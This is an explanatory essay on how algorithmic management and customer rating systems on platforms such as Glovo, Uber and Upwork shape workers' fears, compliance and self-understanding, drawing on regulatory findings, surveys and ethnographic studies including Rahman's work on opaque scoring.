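# How algorithmic management and rating systems change workers' norms and self-understanding

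## What is algorithmic management, and how do ratings decide who works?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work, setting pay and disciplining people. It developed on labour platforms such as Uber, Glovo and Upwork, which match workers with customers for short tasks through an app or website. Many ordinary employers now use it too. The software ranges from simple scheduling tools to, more recently, AI agents that direct people. In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines the term very broadly to include any tool that automates part of a manager's job, even one that only collects data about workers.

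On most platforms, much depends on a worker's rating. "Rating" can mean either the score that one customer gives a worker or the running score that the platform computes from many such scores and other data. For about ten years, researchers have studied how ratings affect what workers fear, what they consider fair, how they treat one another and how they describe themselves. The field is young, and more than two-thirds of the 103 studies and reports that Chigbu (2026) reviewed in *Algorithmic management in the global gig economy* date from 2019 or later.

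### What the software does

Workers encounter algorithmic management most often when it assigns them work. At Glovo, a food delivery company that operates in Italy through its subsidiary Foodinho, software picks the courier for each order. According to the *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024*, issued by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Foodinho told inspectors that the software takes into account the pick-up and drop-off points, the courier's vehicle and its range, other orders from the same shop, the charge left in the courier's phone and the cash the courier is carrying.

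Online freelancers are the clearest example of monitoring. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed 3,830 people who work through platforms entirely online. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens, according to the results, published in May 2026 as *Online platform work in the European Union*. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, evaluates them with a Job Success Score, which affects where they appear in clients' search results (Wang, 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*). Platforms can also automate pay. Glovo's *Privacy Statement for Riders* tells couriers that software calculates their pay from deliveries, distance or hours, depending on the contract.

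Disciplining on a platform usually means deactivation, in which the company closes the worker's account and so ends the work. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers with no human involved, some over suspected fraud and some over low customer ratings, according to its French counterpart, the CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026). The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022 and has stopped, PPC Land (2026) reports. Uber is appealing. It denies that it ever automated a permanent deactivation, and it told Reuters that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If that figure is right, deactivation over low ratings is rare, but the figure doesn't show how many drivers changed their behaviour to avoid it. The EU's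 Platform Work Directive reserves such decisions for humans, but Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, found that only three member states had passed the necessary laws by the start of December 2026.

### One delivery in Florence

The Italian inquiry began after Sebastian Galassi, a Glovo courier, died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022. The system then sent his account an automatic notice of deactivation. Foodinho told the inspectors that an employee had closed the account by hand to stop anyone else using it, and that the message went out by mistake. The inquiry made public unusually detailed information about how a score worked in one city.

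A courier who delivered a Saturday dinner order there in 2022 had booked that time slot days earlier. Couriers had to book their slots on Mondays and Thursdays at four in the afternoon. The Garante had already found in 2021 that Foodinho scored couriers to rank them for booking. The legal site Inside Privacy explained that once the high scorers had taken all the slots, the others got none.

On Saturday the courier must check in between 25 minutes before the slot starts and ten minutes after. When a customer places an order, the software assigns it to a courier. Glovo records the pick-up and delivery times, the distance, the courier's position and route, and any exchange with support staff. Afterwards the customer can give a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The courier sees the totals but cannot tell which customer or order a rating came from.

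All this fed an "excellence score", which covered the courier's last 28 days of work and gave the most recent days the greatest weight. It had four parts. The weights differed by city, and in Florence they were these:

| What the score counted | Weight | Most it could add to a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% | 2.25 |
| Customer feedback | 33% | 1.65 |
| Time worked in high-demand slots | 17% | 0.85 |
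| Turning up for booked slots | 5% | 0.25 |

Customers' opinions determined only a third of the score, less than the volume of work a courier did. High-demand slots totaled six hours a week, generally at dinner time on Saturday and Sunday. A courier who kept weekend evenings free could lose as much as 0.85 points, about half the maximum that customers' opinions could contribute.

The scale was also relative. The system rescaled each part of the score, and then the total, so that the worst courier in the city got 0 and the best got 5. If the lowest value in Florence was 4 and the highest 5, the 4 became 0, and a 4.5 would have become about 2.5. So a courier's score could fall because others had improved, even if the courier did nothing differently. When nearly everyone did well, small differences in customers' feedback became large differences in rank.

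Foodinho told the inspectors that passing an order to another courier did not affect the score or the chance of further orders. The formula may not have penalized this directly, but delivered orders made up 45% of the score, so passing on an order still lowered it unless the courier got another in its place. The company also acknowledged that it could withdraw guaranteed pay for a slot in which a courier had passed orders on.

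According to Foodinho, bad ratings did not close accounts in Italy, although its software listed "Bad rating" as a possible reason for a block, which suspends a courier until they, for instance, renew a document or hand over cash collected from customers. In 2022 the company deactivated 6,369 accounts for other reasons and recorded 53,861 blocked ones. The score affected couriers earlier and less visibly, by determining who could book slots. Glovo has since moved to what it calls "free login", which lets couriers start a session whenever they like, so the competition for slots in Florence has probably ended.

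### Stars, tiers and the threshold

After an Uber trip, the passenger can anonymously give the driver one to five stars, and the app may ask for a reason if the rating is below five. The driver's rating is the average of the last 500, as Uber explains in *How star ratings work*. Each city has a minimum. In *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a presentation on its rules in Minnesota, Uber gave the minimum for Minneapolis as 4.5, the lowest in the United States. Drivers who get close to the minimum receive warnings. Those who fall below it face suspension until they complete a course. They then have several trips to raise their rating, and they permanently lose their account if they don't. Uber doesn't count ratings from abusive riders or complaints about prices, traffic or bad maps.

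A few bad ratings lower a new driver's average more than an experienced driver's. If all the other ratings are five stars, a driver with 500 ratings falls below 4.5 only when 63 of them are one-star, while a driver with 20 ratings falls below it when three are. A passenger may mean four stars as praise, but a driver who received only four-star ratings would average 4.0, well below the threshold.

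Uber states that drivers do not lose their accounts for declining or cancelling trips, but doing either can affect their rewards, so they may still have reason to take trips they would rather refuse. Its loyalty scheme, Uber Pro, sorts drivers into four tiers by points and by goals that may include acceptance rate, cancellation rate, star rating and a measure of driving style. In California, drivers in the higher tiers must keep at least 4.75 stars and cancel no more than 10% of their last 100 accepted requests, or Uber moves them to the bottom tier. Uber's published thresholds for the Platinum tier of Uber Eats Pro require couriers to accept at least half of their offers (70% in some markets), cancel no more than 5%, satisfy 92% of customers and, in some places, make 80% of deliveries on time.

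### When the client chooses from a list

Glovo and Uber choose which worker gets each job. On Upwork or Taskrabbit, a marketplace for household jobs, the client chooses from search results that the platform ranks. In its overview, *Platform work*, Eurofound calls the first arrangement "determined" work, with tight monitoring and little autonomy, and the second "negotiated" work, where the platform connects clients and workers and gives them more freedom.

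The score matters no less when workers have more room. Wang cites 2019 research by Alex Wood and colleagues, which found that freelancers with poorer ratings got less work because of how platforms scored and ranked them. Some could hardly live on the work they still got, although their accounts stayed open. An Uber driver gets a warning and then a suspension, but a freelancer who drops in the search results is told nothing and just gets fewer invitations, which might equally reflect weak demand, a change to the profile or clients' tastes. Wang calls ratings both a market signal and a management tool. This seems right, because clients have good reason to want to know who is reliable, and the platform decides how long an old review keeps reducing the work someone gets.

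### How many people this concerns

Estimates of the number of platform workers in the EU vary widely. The Council of the EU gives 28.3 million in 2022, about as many as work in manufacturing, and expected 43 million by 2025. Surveys find far fewer. Eurostat's pilot survey of 17 countries found that 3.0% of people had done any platform work in the previous twelve months. A later survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, put the share at 2.7%, and only about a fifth of those people had platform work as their main job. Eurofound reports that estimates from representative surveys range from 2% to 5% of EU employment, roughly the size of temporary agency work. The survey figures deserve more trust because the 43 million was a projection, though people still quote it as a count.

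The figures for ordinary employers are much higher but less informative. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers, each from a different firm, in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The OECD attributes these high rates to its broad definition, which includes software that draws up a rota or logs working hours.

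In the four European countries, 35% of firms used tools that evaluate workers, compared with 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to sanction poor performance. These shares must be lower outside the United States, because American firms use every type of tool heavily. In Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, Joint Research Centre researchers describe a survey of 70,316 workers in all EU member states. The survey found that digital monitoring was common and algorithmic management less so. Outside the United States at least, it is still mainly platform workers who lose work because of customer ratings, so findings about Uber drivers do not carry over to an office with a scheduling tool.

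### Complying, identifying, valuing

A courier in Florence who worked every Saturday evening could have had quite different reasons. She may have been *complying*, working Saturday dinners because they raised her score and a higher score brought better slots. She may have *identified* with the score, taking it as a true description of the kind of worker she was. Or she may have come to *value* a high score for its own sake, whatever it measured. People who argue about what ratings do to workers often shift from one of these claims to another.

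A courier who works on Saturdays may be merely complying, but showing this requires a change in the consequence. If Glovo drops the weekend criterion and she stays home the next Saturday, she was working to get slots. Identification shows in how people describe themselves and how they take bad news. She might introduce herself as a top-rated courier, or wonder whether she is any good at the job after a ratings dip that doesn't reduce her slots.

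To show that a courier values her score for its own sake, we would need to see her give up earnings, or serve customers worse, to protect it when it no longer earns her anything. Pride in her skill could lead to very similar behavior. In principle, we could distinguish the two by telling her that the system had mixed up her score with someone else's. She should lose interest in that number if she cared about it as evidence of her skill, whereas still wanting it to go up would mean she values the number itself.

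These are not stages that everyone passes through. One driver can obey the rating system for years while despising it, and another can be proud of a 4.95 rating and still cheat to keep it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about workers' inner lives comes from interviews and from ethnography, in which the researcher spends long periods among workers or does the job. These methods can reveal things researchers didn't think to ask about. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other industry stakeholders in India, and found that workers believed humans made decisions that the platforms leave to software. Sixteen workers are too few to show how widespread that belief is, and interviewers hear workers' reasons only as the workers remember and choose to present them.

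Surveys can show how common something is if their samples are representative. The Joint Research Centre's sample represents the working-age population of the EU. Eurofound used a convenience sample of 3,830 online workers, people the researchers could easily reach, so its finding that 43% work under "comprehensive control" may not hold for online workers in general. It is also hard to identify causes from a single survey. If closely scored workers turn out to be more anxious, the scoring may have made them anxious, or people in a weak position may end up in closely scored jobs.

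Experiments deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to, for example, a human or an automated manager, so that a later difference between the groups must come from the manager. But they tend to be short and have small stakes. An experimenter can see within an hour whether people comply with a score, whereas people presumably take months to come to value one. Chigbu counted 36 studies that rely on interviews, fieldwork or similar methods, 18 quantitative studies and only four that combine the two. The quantitative designs Chigbu lists include surveys, diary studies and crash statistics, but no experiments.

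## Why do ratings make workers anxious?

Workers with nearly perfect ratings often worry about them, and with some reason. On many platforms almost everyone scores close to the maximum, so even a four-star rating can put a worker below most others. If the platform sets a minimum score or ranks workers in search results, even a small drop can lose them work. Workers who can't find out what caused a drop don't know how to prevent the next one.

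### How four stars became a bad mark

Ratings on online marketplaces tend to climb over time. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) studied a marketplace where ratings had risen until many were at the top of the scale. Part of the rise came from customers being more satisfied, but at least 35–45% of it came from customers applying lower standards.

One explanation for high ratings is that future customers compare a worker's score with everyone else's, so what counts as bad depends on the current average. Customers are also reluctant to give bad ratings, perhaps because they fear retaliation or feel guilty about harming the worker, as Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* explains. Mildly disappointed customers therefore round up, which raises the average, and later customers have to round up further to spare the worker. Eventually most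 scores are close to five, and a worker with four stars looks worse than nearly everybody else.

The marketplace also provided a test of this account when it introduced a new kind of feedback that was private at first. Customers were candid in it, but when the platform suddenly made it public, the scores began to inflate too. Better work can't easily explain why the rise began then. *Reputation Inflation* (2022), a later version of the paper, showed that average ratings had risen in five online marketplaces.

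Inflated ratings are less useful to customers because they drastically reduce the information that distinguishes good workers from bad ones (Garg and Johari, 2018). For workers, inflation means that only a few tenths of a point may separate an ordinary score from an unacceptable one.

### What a cut-off does to a small drop

A hypothetical platform closes the account of any driver whose average rating falls below 4.6. Two drivers each average 4.80, one over 50 ratings and the other over 500. The table shows what happens if some of their five-star ratings become one-star ratings.

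| Ratings counted | One-star ratings in place of fives | New average | Keeps the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4.64 | Yes |
| 50 | 3 | 4.56 | No |
| 500 | 3 | 4.78 | Yes |
| 500 | 25 | 4.60 | Yes |
| 500 | 26 | 4.59 | No |

The two drivers lose their accounts at similar shares of bad ratings, 6% for the newer driver and 5.2% for the experienced one, but the newer driver is much more likely to reach that limit through bad luck. Suppose that one customer in fifty gives one star where the driver deserved five, because of a traffic jam or a bad mood. The newer driver then has about an 8% chance of getting three or more of these among 50 ratings. The experienced driver's chance of getting 26 or more among 500 is less than one in 50,000.

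So experience should make drivers calmer, at least on a platform that computes a simple average and publishes the cut-off. Uber comes fairly close to this, and its drivers can calculate where they stand. Even the most experienced freelancers worry on a platform with a secret formula, where they can't do this calculation.

### The invisible cage

Hatim Rahman, who teaches management at Northwestern University, conducted the best-known study of such a platform. For more than three years he followed a large freelance marketplace, which he calls TalentFinder. He registered as a user, interviewed freelancers and clients, and read the company's communications and its discussion forums. He published the findings as *The Invisible Cage* (2021) and developed them in a 2024 book, *Inside the Invisible Cage*.

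Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* reports that when Rahman joined the platform, freelancers could understand their scores. Clients rated each project, and more valuable projects counted for more. But freelancers had learned to game the system, and nearly all had close to five stars, so the platform's software could no longer use the ratings to decide whom to recommend. The company replaced the old score with one whose formula it kept secret, and far fewer freelancers got top marks.

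Freelancers now had to wait until after a project to see how it affected their scores. Some scores rose, some didn't move, and others fell even though the freelancer could not detect anything that had gone wrong. In an account of the study for the Marxist Sociology Blog, Rahman writes that freelancers tried to work out the formula but could never confirm their guesses, because either the algorithm had changed or other freelancers had seen it behave differently. One of the highest-rated freelancers compared it to getting a grade in a class without knowing the criteria. Freelancers had no way to appeal or ask for more information.

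Rahman told Gaskell's readers he was most surprised that the best and most experienced freelancers were no better than others at figuring out the algorithm. Even those whose scores hadn't changed were "very much on edge."

In his 2019 dissertation, *Invisible cages*, Rahman called the result "superstitious reactivity". Researchers use "reactivity" to mean that people change their behavior because someone is measuring them, and they normally assume that those people know roughly what the measure is. These freelancers could never verify whether anything they did had affected their success. A freelancer who answered every message within an hour and then saw her score rise might keep doing so for years without learning that the formula ignored response times.

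Freelancers reacted in two main ways. Some experimented with how they worked to see what would bring their score back up, while others limited their activity on the platform. Their choice depended on how successful they were, whether their score had recently fallen, and how much they needed the platform's income to live. Highly rated freelancers who earned much of their income there tended to experiment if their score had recently fallen, and otherwise to limit their activity to protect it.

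Freelancers who depended on the platform and whose scores had dropped tried to persuade clients to deal with them outside it, even though this could get their accounts suspended. Those who depended on it less looked for work elsewhere but found that no other platform offered the same access to clients.

At TalentFinder, scores determined which freelancers got future clients, so turning down a risky project to protect a score could be prudent, even though it meant giving up money. Compliance by people with a lot to lose is enough to explain these reactions, without assuming that they valued the score for its own sake.

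The study leaves some doubt about how much of the anxiety came from opacity. The new system hid the criteria, but it also took top scores away from many people, and a stricter system with a published formula would have frightened them too. The best evidence that opacity itself mattered is that freelancers whose scores had not changed were also uneasy, though they may have been reacting to what happened to others. The study also covers only one platform.

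Rahman defines the "invisible cage" as a form of control in which both the criteria for success and the changes to them are unpredictable. His title plays on the sociologist Max Weber's "iron cage", an image of life under rigid, rational rules that people at least know. In *Hatim Rahman's "Inside the Invisible Cage"* (2024), a blog post about his book, he explains that this control is invisible because a company can change the criteria without notice, explanation or recourse, and a cage because algorithms increasingly control people's opportunities and people have no say in it.

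The word "cage" can apply to a website that anyone can leave because the lack of comparable platforms made leaving hard. Workers who left also might not have left their scores behind. In the abstract of *Book Talk*, a talk at Rutgers University, Rahman describes platforms sharing workers' ratings with other platforms and organizations without the workers' consent.

Freelancers had formally agreed to all this, but none of those Rahman interviewed mentioned having read the terms of service. Under one clause, TalentFinder could remove any feedback it judged to be against its business interests but had no obligation to remove anything, so a freelancer had no right to make it delete an unfair review.

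### When the rules are an experiment

Some of the changes that freelancers could not explain may have been tests. Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran (2023), in *The Experimental Hand*, traced how one of the world's largest labour platforms experimented on its workers over more than a decade. At first the platform asked workers to opt in, but later it assigned them to test and control groups without telling them. Eventually it was testing many features constantly, still without their knowledge or consent. The tests included different ways of scoring work and listing skills, and they affected both workers' ratings and how much work they received, according to *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* on the blog Law in Action.

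Freelancers may have told one another contradictory stories because the platform scored different groups with different formulas. Two people comparing notes could then both be right about their own scores and wrong about each other's. This also suggests that publishing a formula once would not be enough if the platform keeps varying it.

Workers' autonomy grew while they could choose whether to take part in the tests, then shrank when the tests became hidden. Eventually they came to treat the loss as normal. Their expectations of whoever controls their work had changed, but that doesn't mean they approved. In an article for Imperial College London, Tim Weiss reports that workers felt frustrated and apathetic, and that some had started to think the platform saw them as lab rats. He also quotes Uber's 2018 statement that it had more than 1,000 experiments running at any given time. Uber was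 describing how it improved service for customers, and we can't tell from the figure how many of the experiments affected drivers' pay or ratings.

### Working for nothing to stay safe

Freelancers depended on their reputations long before platforms existed. A designer got work because former clients recommended her, and people in the trade knew which clients were impossible to please. Wood and Lehdonvirta (2022), in *Platforms disrupting reputation*, argue that platforms have changed who recognizes good work, who holds power over a reputation and how openly it forms. They call the fear that results from these changes "reputational insecurity". They draw on participant observation and 70 interviews with remote platform workers in cities including London, New York and Manila.

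Their interviewees worried constantly about a single bad rating from an unfair or malicious client. The University of Bristol Business School's *Are tech companies ‘algorithmically amplifying’ insecurity in the gig economy?* reports that many felt one low score could outweigh a long list of good ones and make them practically invisible on the platform. With a simple average, one bad rating would barely change the score of anyone with a long record. In the example above, it takes the experienced driver from 4.80 to 4.79. But freelancers who don't know the formula can't rule out a larger drop, and because scores bunch near the top, even a small fall could put many competitors ahead of them in a search.

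To avoid a harmful rating, some freelancers kept making free revisions until the client seemed happy. Others, when they sensed that a client was dissatisfied, canceled the contract and handed over the finished work for nothing. Freelancers in another study, which its researchers summarize on the website of the Journal of Management Studies, accepted lower pay in exchange for good reviews. A count of deactivated accounts misses this lost income. These concessions also tend to keep scores high, which would hide how dissatisfied clients are and add to the rating inflation that made the freelancers nervous.

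Free revisions are a response to a particular client, but workers also take precautions based on guesses about the algorithm. On platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, the software's decisions are often hard to understand and change quickly, so workers keep adapting to mechanisms they only assume exist. They do what they guess the algorithm rewards, to avoid a penalty that may never come. Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021), in *Pacifying the Algorithm*, call this anticipatory compliance. Suppose a freelancer believes that turning down invitations lowers her ranking. She accepts jobs she doesn't want, nothing bad happens, and she concludes that the precaution is working. If her belief is false, she can't find out without declining an invitation and risking the penalty.

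For *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers who use Chinese food delivery platforms. Customers could see the courier's position on a map, the expected arrival time and the stage of the order, but little or nothing of what caused a delay, such as a slow restaurant, the courier's other orders or a locked gate. They tended to explain delays by the courier's character, reading a dot that had stopped moving as laziness and a later arrival time as a broken promise.

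Couriers knew this and, to avoid complaints, chose routes that would look right on the screen, even when another route made more practical sense. A courier who avoids a shortcut because it would look like a detour does the job less well, but he isn't necessarily wrong to do so, because complaints and poor reviews can reduce his income and future orders. The interviewers asked customers open questions and avoided mentioning location, times or routes, so the customers probably brought up the tracking data themselves. But a sample of 40 people recruited through social media can't show how many customers jump to such conclusions, or how often couriers change a route because of them.

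The moral judgment makes this anxiety different from worry about a formula. A courier may fear losing orders and also resent that a stranger thinks he is lazy. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* (2025), a study of online crowdwork, argues that the loss of context in the data affects whether workers comply with, alter or resist surveillance.

### How common the fear is

The most useful figures come from the Gig Rights Project, which surveyed 510 platform workers in the UK between March and June 2022. Half of them, 257, did local work such as driving and delivery, and 253 worked remotely through Upwork. Martindale, Wood and Burchell (2024), in *What do platform workers in the UK gig economy want?*, compared some of the answers with those of workers in general, from the 2017 Skills and Employment Survey:

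| What people feared | Platform workers, 2022 | All UK workers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair feedback that affects future income | 67% | not asked |
| Future pay | 65% | about 25% |
| Unexpected changes to their hours | 50% | 7% |
| Losing their livelihood within 12 months | 40% | about 9% |

Among self-employed people in the 2017 survey, 14% thought they might become unemployed within a year, so self-employment alone doesn't explain the 40%. Some of the gap may arise because the platform workers answered during a cost-of-living crisis and were younger, with a median age of 33, compared with 48 for the self-employed in 2017.

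*Beyond the 'Gig Economy'* (Wood, Martindale and Burchell, 2025) found that remote workers had significantly better pay, more flexibility and less work-related insecurity than local workers. Yet when the survey asked people to pick the three labor rights that would help them most, local workers were 19 percentage points less likely than remote workers to choose protection against unfair dismissal, which included deactivation. The comparison controlled for age, gender, education and whether people were born in the UK. This may be because local workers had more urgent needs, and they were more likely to choose paid holiday. Across the whole sample, 41% chose the minimum wage and 30% chose protection from dismissal. Just over half earned less than the minimum wage at the time, so much of their insecurity may have had little to do with ratings, a possibility that a later section examines.

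These percentages describe only the people who answered, because the survey did not draw a random sample of platform workers and the researchers did not intend it to be representative. To find local workers, they placed advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that reached 1.2 million people. About 15,500 clicked, and 257 ended up in the data. People with a grievance may have been more willing to click and answer a long list of questions. To find remote workers, the researchers posted the survey on Upwork as a job that paid £10 (Wood, 2025, *The Gig Rights Project Survey, 2022*), which could not reach freelancers who had already given up on Upwork, perhaps because of their scores. The true share of workers who fear unfair feedback could therefore be higher or lower than 67%.

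One survey cannot show that ratings cause workers' fear of unfair feedback, especially without a comparable group of unrated freelancers. Agreement with a survey statement also doesn't show how much a worker worries, since someone who agrees that she worries about unfair feedback may lie awake over it or think of it twice a year.

The University of Bristol's *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat* reports that Wood and Lehdonvirta's research also drew on surveys in which 67% of 436 UK workers and 62% of 430 workers elsewhere in Europe had the same worry. The UK respondents may largely be the same people as in the Gig Rights survey, so the European figure is the better confirmation. The fear seems to be common, but it is unclear how common. Workers who have it may still like their work, since *Stressed or happy* (2025) found that gig workers can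 be both stressed and satisfied with their jobs.

### The case for ratings

A company in Chicago that hires a programmer in Manila has to trust someone it will never meet. The company would struggle to enforce a contract abroad if the programmer passed its code to a competitor, and the programmer would have little chance in an American court if the company didn't pay. *Algorithms control workers. Here is one example how*, an extract from Rahman's book in Fast Company Middle East, calls this a "trust gap". Ratings help close it by showing each side how the other has treated people before. Even Filippas and colleagues, who showed how ratings decay, accept that many studies have found them effective at giving strangers the information they need about each other.

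Ratings may also help people whom customers would otherwise distrust. A 2017 study by Abrahao, Parigi, Gupta and Cook, cited in *How Managers Maintain Control Through Collaborative Repair*, reported that reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users. If the same holds for labour platforms, a programmer from a country that clients look down on has more to gain from a visible record than one they would have trusted anyway. Newcomers can't benefit in this way because they have no ratings. This also makes them hard for the algorithm to recommend, and Rahman found that they did things that inadvertently lowered their wages.

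Another argument for ratings is that they can replace an arbitrary boss. A supervisor who dislikes a worker can ruin her working life, whereas one hostile customer among 500 barely affects her average. Platform workers seem to value having no supervisor. Martindale and colleagues review two British surveys in which about 10% of workers in one and fewer than 20% in the other were dissatisfied with their independence or flexibility. These answers are about freedom in general, however, and a worker can enjoy choosing her hours and still dread her rating. Averaging also doesn't remove a prejudice that many customers share. If a tenth of passengers mark a driver down for his accent, his score will stay lower however many trips he makes.

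Workers who are scored still have nobody to complain to. Gaskell describes research at Carnegie Mellon University which found that people were mostly happy to be managed by AI while everything ran smoothly, but that the relationship deteriorated rapidly when there was a disagreement or they wanted to change something. Rahman writes on the Marxist Sociology Blog that the freelancers he studied were frustrated by not understanding the formula, and even more by having no way to appeal or get more information.

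Platforms have a better argument for secrecy than their critics sometimes allow. TalentFinder had a score that freelancers understood, but so many of them learned to get five stars that it stopped working. That hurts clients, who can't tell workers apart, and good freelancers, who can't stand out. But platforms also had a self-interested reason to hide the formula. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 511*, Rahman suggests that they have favored opacity because it limits their exposure to lawsuits as well as to gaming.

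The worry about gaming justifies hiding some of the formula from everyone, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to tell one freelancer which project lowered her score, or to look at a review she believes is malicious. A company could correct a mistaken rating without revealing the formula's weights, and TalentFinder had already given itself the power to remove one. Explaining individual drops is riskier, because freelancers might pool enough explanations on a forum to reconstruct the formula. Even so, a platform could explain only the large drops that cause people to lose work.

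## How do workers game the algorithm, and does it free them?

Platforms keep their formulas secret partly to stop gaming, which means manipulating a measure or the matching rules to gain an advantage without doing the work better. Drivers, couriers, freelancers and warehouse workers have still found ways to get more money, rest or security from the software than its designers intended. Some researchers see this as resistance. Others suspect that it draws workers further into the system, or even helps the company improve it.

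### What workers act on

Some workers try to influence their ratings directly. Freelancers ask clients to promise five stars in advance, and drivers avoid passengers who seem likely to mark them down. Cameron and Rahman (2022), in *Expanding the Locus of Resistance*, describe a freelancer who would not start a project without "a promise of 5 stars and a nice review". Another bid very low and told the client the discount was in exchange for a perfect rating.

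Workers also try to influence how apps match them with jobs, by declining jobs, moving to a better spot or switching off their apps together. Delivery platforms often raise the fee for an order when few couriers seem to be available. A group of couriers can therefore log off in one area, wait for the fee to rise and log back on to collect it, according to *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026). To qualify for guaranteed hourly pay, ride-hailing drivers have parked where the app could detect them but passengers were unlikely to request a ride.

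Workers also manipulate the data that the software receives. Couriers fake their location, or swap, rent and duplicate accounts. Managers at one delivery platform noticed that orders kept going to the same few couriers, and later found that these couriers had duplicate accounts. Cameron and Rahman cite a 2020 news report that Amazon delivery drivers hung their phones in trees near distribution centers so that the software would treat them as closer to the next job.

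Finally, workers can take customers off the platform, the only one of these practices that removes work from the algorithm's control. Some ride-hailing drivers have encouraged passengers to switch to a competitor that treats drivers better, and freelancers on the marketplace that Rahman studied risked suspension by trying to deal with clients privately. A private job adds nothing to the worker's rating, so this only suits people who don't need the job on their record.

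### Theories of a hidden system

Workers can't inspect the software, so they need a theory of how it works to game it. They often start from something odd they have noticed. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), an Amazon warehouse worker recalls managers announcing, in the first week, how many packages the worker had handled. The worker wondered how they knew and searched online rather than ask a manager.

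Another worker assumed that the computer tracked everything, because a manager had scanned her badge and told her this would stop the computer from marking her as off task. Later she moved to a job fetching empty containers and noticed that nobody scanned her badge any more. She asked, and learned that managers entered her time by hand. She could correct her assumption because she had a manager to ask, which most platform workers don't.

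Workers also have theories about the company's intentions. Heiland, cited by Dasgupta and colleagues, found that some couriers see the algorithm as flawed but neutral, others see it as a tool of control, and one courier can hold both views. These views affect what couriers do next. A courier who thinks a low offer is a glitch might wait for the next one, while one who thinks the company is testing how little he will accept has a reason to refuse.

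Such theories can easily go wrong. Suppose a courier declines three poor offers and the fourth pays more. He concludes that declining raises his fees and tells others. But the fee may have risen because the dinner rush started or other couriers went home. Couriers who try his method on a busy evening will seem to confirm it, and those for whom it fails may not report back. Advice can also lose its context as it spreads. The warehouse workers relied mainly on online groups with members from many sites, so a tip that worked for one person's role and equipment could fail for another.

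Companies may unintentionally make this worse by trying to stop the tricks that work, which managers can find by looking for strange payments or movements in the data. Useless tricks leave no such traces, so nobody blocks them and workers can go on believing in them. As a result, the advice that survives longest in workers' groups may not be the best.

### Before, during and after a job

Cameron and Rahman compared two of the largest labour platforms, a ride-hailing company and a freelance marketplace. Cameron worked as a driver, and Rahman used the marketplace as both freelancer and client. Between them they conducted 107 interviews with drivers and 77 with freelancers and clients. They found that workers have the most room to resist before a job starts, less during it and least afterwards.

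Before a job starts, the customer knows little about what the worker is doing and can't yet give a rating. Drivers used this time to phone passengers, supposedly to confirm a name but really to learn the destination, which the app hid. One driver refused to start a trip for anyone who failed what he called the "attitude test". Another canceled as soon as a passenger wrote that he was in a rush, expecting him to resent every yellow light. Canceling also counted against the driver, but he preferred that to risking a low rating.

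Once the job begins, the customer can watch the worker and will soon rate them, so workers often need the customer's cooperation to protect their score. One freelancer sent a client a draft of a business card, and the client ended the contract without a word. The freelancer finished the work anyway and learned a week later that the client had given 3.65 stars.

How platforms controlled workers also shaped how workers resisted. Because the companies had customers judge each job, workers could influence the algorithm by influencing customers, often where the company couldn't see it. And because a rating lasts longer than the job, workers spent unpaid time protecting theirs before the job began. This pattern probably depends on how the work is monitored. In a warehouse, where scanners record the work and no customer is present, workers use many tricks in the middle of a task.

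### Playing to "make out"

The idea that gaming could serve the employer is older than the platforms. In the 1970s the sociologist Michael Burawoy worked in an American factory that paid piece rates, and described it in his 1979 book *Manufacturing Consent*. *Manufacturing Consent revisited* (Burawoy, 2012) presents factory discipline as a mixture of coercion and consent, in which production quotas gave rise to a "game of making out".

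In the game Minotakis (2026) describes in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, operators earned extra pay for output above 100% of the standard. Each operator chose a target, perhaps 125% or 140%, depending on the machine, the job and their experience. Workers called reaching it "making out". Everyone recognized 140% as the ceiling, and workers disciplined those who went over it. Foremen helped operators reach their targets. When workers thought a rate was impossible, they held back their output.

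Burawoy argued that playing this game produced consent to its rules. An operator who is trying to make out has to take the piece rate as given. He concentrates on getting a good machine and finding shortcuts. He also competes with other workers for the easier jobs, so some of the conflict that might have been with management is with colleagues instead. His extra effort produces more for the company without anyone forcing him, and he thinks less about who set the rate or who gets the profit.

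"Consent" here means willing cooperation, which doesn't require the operator to believe the rate is fair. Burawoy himself was absorbed in making out even though he believed it furthered his own exploitation, and he didn't think the extra money could explain how hard he worked.

But people often play by rules they would change if they could. An operator might try all week to hit his target and still argue for a better rate at a union meeting. Burawoy's conclusion holds only if playing makes workers less inclined to contest the rules, and his own absorption in the game is weak evidence that it does.

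The argument also may not carry over to apps. The factory's operators knew their rates and standards, whereas couriers face hidden rules and sudden changes in pay, which Minotakis thinks make their consent more precarious. Workers in the factory's era also had more protection against losing their jobs, and Burawoy later admitted that he had not foreseen the political attack on organized labor in the 1980s. When a bad score can end someone's income, fear may explain much of the effort that Burawoy's argument would attribute to consent.

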